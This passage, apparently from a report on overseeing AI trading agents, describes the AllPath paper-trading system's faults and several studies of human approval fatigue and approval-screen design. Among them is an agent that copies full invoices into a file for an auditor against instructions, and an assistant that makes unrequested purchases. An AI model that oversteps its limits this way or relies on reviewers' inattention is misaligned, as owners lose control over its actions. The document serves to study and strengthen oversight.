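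Code could not detect anything wrong with the two rejected proposals. Chip shares had risen, so the strategies were waiting for lower prices that might not come. The agent proposed buying near the current price and, in one case, also raising the position size limits. The operator believed that chip shares move in cycles and preferred to wait. Only a person with a view of the market can raise this kind of disagreement, but nothing in the paper shows that the operator was right. The explanation also comes from the operator's memory and was written down about two weeks after the second rejection.

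Without approval, the agent revised its strategies far more often. Of the 56 revisions, 32 were on the paper account and 24 were on a separate record of the operator's real holdings, which can't send orders. All 56 rewrote a thesis, 49 edited existing rules, and 16 added new ones. The agent moved four stops closer to the market price and five further away, which shows no sign of a steady loosening of its limits. The gates rejected nothing, but this is weak evidence of quality because they don't judge whether a rule is sensible.

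The operator later removed 11 of the 19 rules the agent had added, after a median of eight days. Four of these removals came from a single decision on 8 September to delete the options rule from all four strategies, so the 11 removals represent at most eight separate decisions. A removal doesn't prove that a rule was wrong, because the operator may have been reorganizing the strategy for other reasons or may have removed a good rule by mistake. Some of the rules that stayed may also be bad. Judging a rule would require comparing the account's results with and without it, which *AllPath* doesn't do.

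They do show that the operator still reviewed changes after the approval step was removed, but only once the changes were in force. Approval typically delayed a good change by about nine hours. Without it, a rule the operator didn't want typically stayed in force for about a week. The delay seems minor for a change to a long-term strategy.

The comparison is limited because the account had only one operator, Tian Zhang, who is also the paper's first author. The two periods ran one after the other in different markets, and the first produced only six proposals. The chat revisions were made in the same market as the automatic ones, but they came from conversations with the operator, who was presumably more likely to approve them. Only twelve share orders went through the approval queue, and the operator approved eleven. No real money was at risk, and the paper doesn't report the account's return.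 The comparison is good evidence that such rejections and removals happen, but it can't show that either arrangement is safer.

The second arrangement included an automatic safeguard. If the account had fallen too far below its peak, revisions would have needed approval again until the operator reset the system. The account never fell that far, so the safeguard remains untested.

### Faults that passed every gate

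The most serious fault in AllPath left the account without stop-loss protection for days. Four strategies that the operator regarded as live had the status "draft", and the monitoring code checks only active strategies, so none of their stop-losses could have triggered. Meanwhile, every page displayed the strategies as normal.

Each part worked as its designer intended. The monitoring code reasonably ignored drafts, and the pages showed the contents of the files correctly. But no page showed whether the code was monitoring a strategy. The operator found the problem by hand, and unmonitored strategies now have a permanent "not monitored" label. A drawback of the freeze is that only the operator can change a strategy's status, so the agent couldn't have switched the monitoring on even if it had noticed the problem.

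Doing nothing is a safe default for a purchase but not for a stop-loss, as with STEWARD's failed calls. A component that receives a strategy from another should therefore report which rules it has accepted and is monitoring.

Another fault occurred between the execution component and the broker. AllPath tried to trade options while the market was closed, and the broker's server replied with code 200, which normally means that a web request succeeded. The reply contained no order number because no order existed, but AllPath recorded the order as submitted. This used up five rules that can trigger only once, so they would not have fired again until someone reset them.

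The system recorded trades that had never happened, which is the opposite of the earlier example, where a lost confirmation can cause a duplicate purchase and turn 50 shares into 100. If a rule meant to sell a falling position fails this way, the owner may think the position is gone while it continues to lose money. The operator noticed the mistake by reading the journal. AllPath now treats a reply without an order number as an error. Comparing its own records with the broker's list of orders would be a stronger check, because it would also catch an order that the broker accepted and later cancelled.

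The operator also once mistook an order's submission time for the time of purchase. The order was submitted at 16:27 on a Monday, after the market had closed, and the purchase happened at 09:34 on Tuesday. A person who approves trades using a screen that can be misread this way may think the account holds shares it doesn't yet own.

*AllPath* lists 20 faults and design problems. A reviewer who tried to break the software found 13 of them before the code went live, including one that could have executed the same order twice. Another six appeared only in operation, and a backtest would probably have missed them because it doesn't include strange replies from a broker or an operator misreading a page.

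### When people stop reading what they approve

Twelve orders in seven and a half weeks are too few to tire anyone. STEWARD sent 492 orders in five months, or about five per trading day. An agent that reviews its account every few minutes could ask for approval far more often. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, *approval fatigue* means that people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". Most evidence on approval fatigue comes from coding agents, which ask before they run a command or change a file.

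Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The operator of AllPath approved 53 of the 54 chat revisions that got a decision, about the same rate, and may have read each one closely.

A better test of human approval is to plant a dangerous request and count how many people refuse it. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automatic checker blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

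Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making that checker the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in a test environment where mistakes couldn't harm their own projects, which probably made them less careful. But the stakes were equally low at the start and the end of a session, so they don't explain the decline. An owner could run a similar test by occasionally adding a bad order to the approval queue, with code that stops it from reaching the broker.

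According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study, in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some of them had probably switched from approving actions beforehand to supervising the agent as it worked. Such supervision is less suitable for trading, because an owner can't undo a purchase the way a programmer can restore a file.

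Skipping approval requests can do damage in coding too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval, and 31 involved requests that showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

People give a more flattering account of their own habits. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skim them, and 21 per cent said they approve by default (some gave more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. In an interview before the survey, one practitioner said that having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster.

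The same trend appears in reviews of finished code, where people have more time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents in 2025. Approvals rose from 27.9 per cent in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4 per cent in the last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22 per cent. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. However, some of the extra trust may have been justified, since the agents may have improved and Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality.

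Setting rules in advance could reduce the number of approval requests, but it can fail if people don't commit to the rules. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to approve every action allowed 40.3 per cent of these seven, or about 32 per cent if a fairly harmless phone call to the airport is excluded.

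People in another group first chose a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. They then let more of the unrequested actions through than the people without rules did, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead. A trading rule such as "ask me before buying options" has the same weakness, because it doesn't limit the agent if the owner approves every request. A rule such as "never buy options" does limit the agent, as long as code enforces it.

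Asking people to approve larger decisions may work better than asking them to approve each small one. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Anthropic's coding agent proposes, compared with 3 per cent of its individual requests. The plans may be wrong more often, but a plan also gives a person more to consider. In a post on Alpaca's website, Fedor Panteleev describes a paper-trading system in which a model checks each trade proposal before a person sees its thesis, warnings and planned exits. Over 18 days, 26 of 82 proposals were approved. The post doesn't separate the model's rejections from the person's, so the low approval rate may have little to do with how closely the person reviewed the proposals.

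### What an approver has to see

Even a careful approver can miss a problem that the screen doesn't show. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval requests in products show a raw command on a single line. The equivalent in trading is "Buy 50 shares at $101. Approve?", which leaves out almost all the information an approver would need to tell whether the purchase is a mistake.

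*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the extra information helps. In one example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. The agent copies the full invoices into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so the approver can spot the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

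Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. They used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
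| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came simply from giving people the facts. Arranging them better also seemed to help, but with 20 people per screen, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance (an adjusted reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8). People using the best screen still approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests, although half of all requests were harmful and they had good reason to be suspicious. In a real account, where bad orders are rarer, people may well pay less attention.

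Hossain and colleagues recommend showing the user's original instruction, the exact action, its combined effect with earlier steps, and links to the records behind each statement. The details should come from code that records what the agent did, because the agent's own description may be wrong. For the chipmaker order, a screen along these lines might show:

| On the screen | Mistake it could reveal |
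|---|---|
| The owner's rule: at most $12,000 in any one company | The order breaks or stretches the owner's own limit |
| Buy 50 shares at no more than $101, or $5,050 in total | The quantity or price differs from the proposal |
| Holding after the purchase, including unfilled orders | This is the third small order for the same company |
| Largest possible loss on the whole position | A protective option is missing |
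| Original headline, its source and any second source | The news is unconfirmed or comes from a copy |
| Price when the agent proposed the order and price now | The reason for buying has disappeared |

The row on the largest loss would expose the missing put in the earlier options example, though code should still enforce a limit.

AllPath's approval page already handles the last row well. In its demonstration data, a rule to buy $2,000 of AMD shares below $155 triggers at $154.62. By the time the operator opens the page, the price is $164.15, and the page shows the 6.2 per cent rise since the trigger, so the operator can see at once that the dip is over. For revisions, the page compares the proposal with the current file and warns if the file has changed since the agent wrote the proposal.

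More information doesn't always improve a check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's work, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more defects on some than on others. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that a redesigned display of an agent's steps made people more confident, especially when they were wrong. The approver, like a reviewing model, needs to see something the agent didn't write, such as the company's own filing.

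Leaving fewer decisions to the person also helps. When Hossain and colleagues let their monitoring code block actions by itself, harmful actions by one agent fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs, while the legitimate tasks it completed fell from 104 to 100. They suggest letting code decide the clear cases and sending a person those where evidence is missing. In trading, code would reject an order over the cash limit without asking the owner, who would decide on a purchase based on a single unconfirmed report.

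### The price of waiting

Approval also takes time, and prices move while orders wait. AllPath's agent wrote itself a note about this after its orders had waited 20 to 120 minutes. One rule was supposed to sell shares of the chipmaker Micron above $1,050, but the sale went through at $1,038. Another was supposed to buy below $1,030 but bought at $1,034. The agent concluded that it should treat each such price as a zone of about 1 per cent either side, and not regard a trade inside that zone as a fault in the rule.

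A difference of about 1 per cent is usually tolerable when a share is held for weeks. It is less tolerable when the share is falling quickly, and AllPath let its stop-loss rules sell without approval for strategies set to "auto". An owner who requires approval for every sale has to decide what happens if nobody answers, because the account still holds the share after the request expires.
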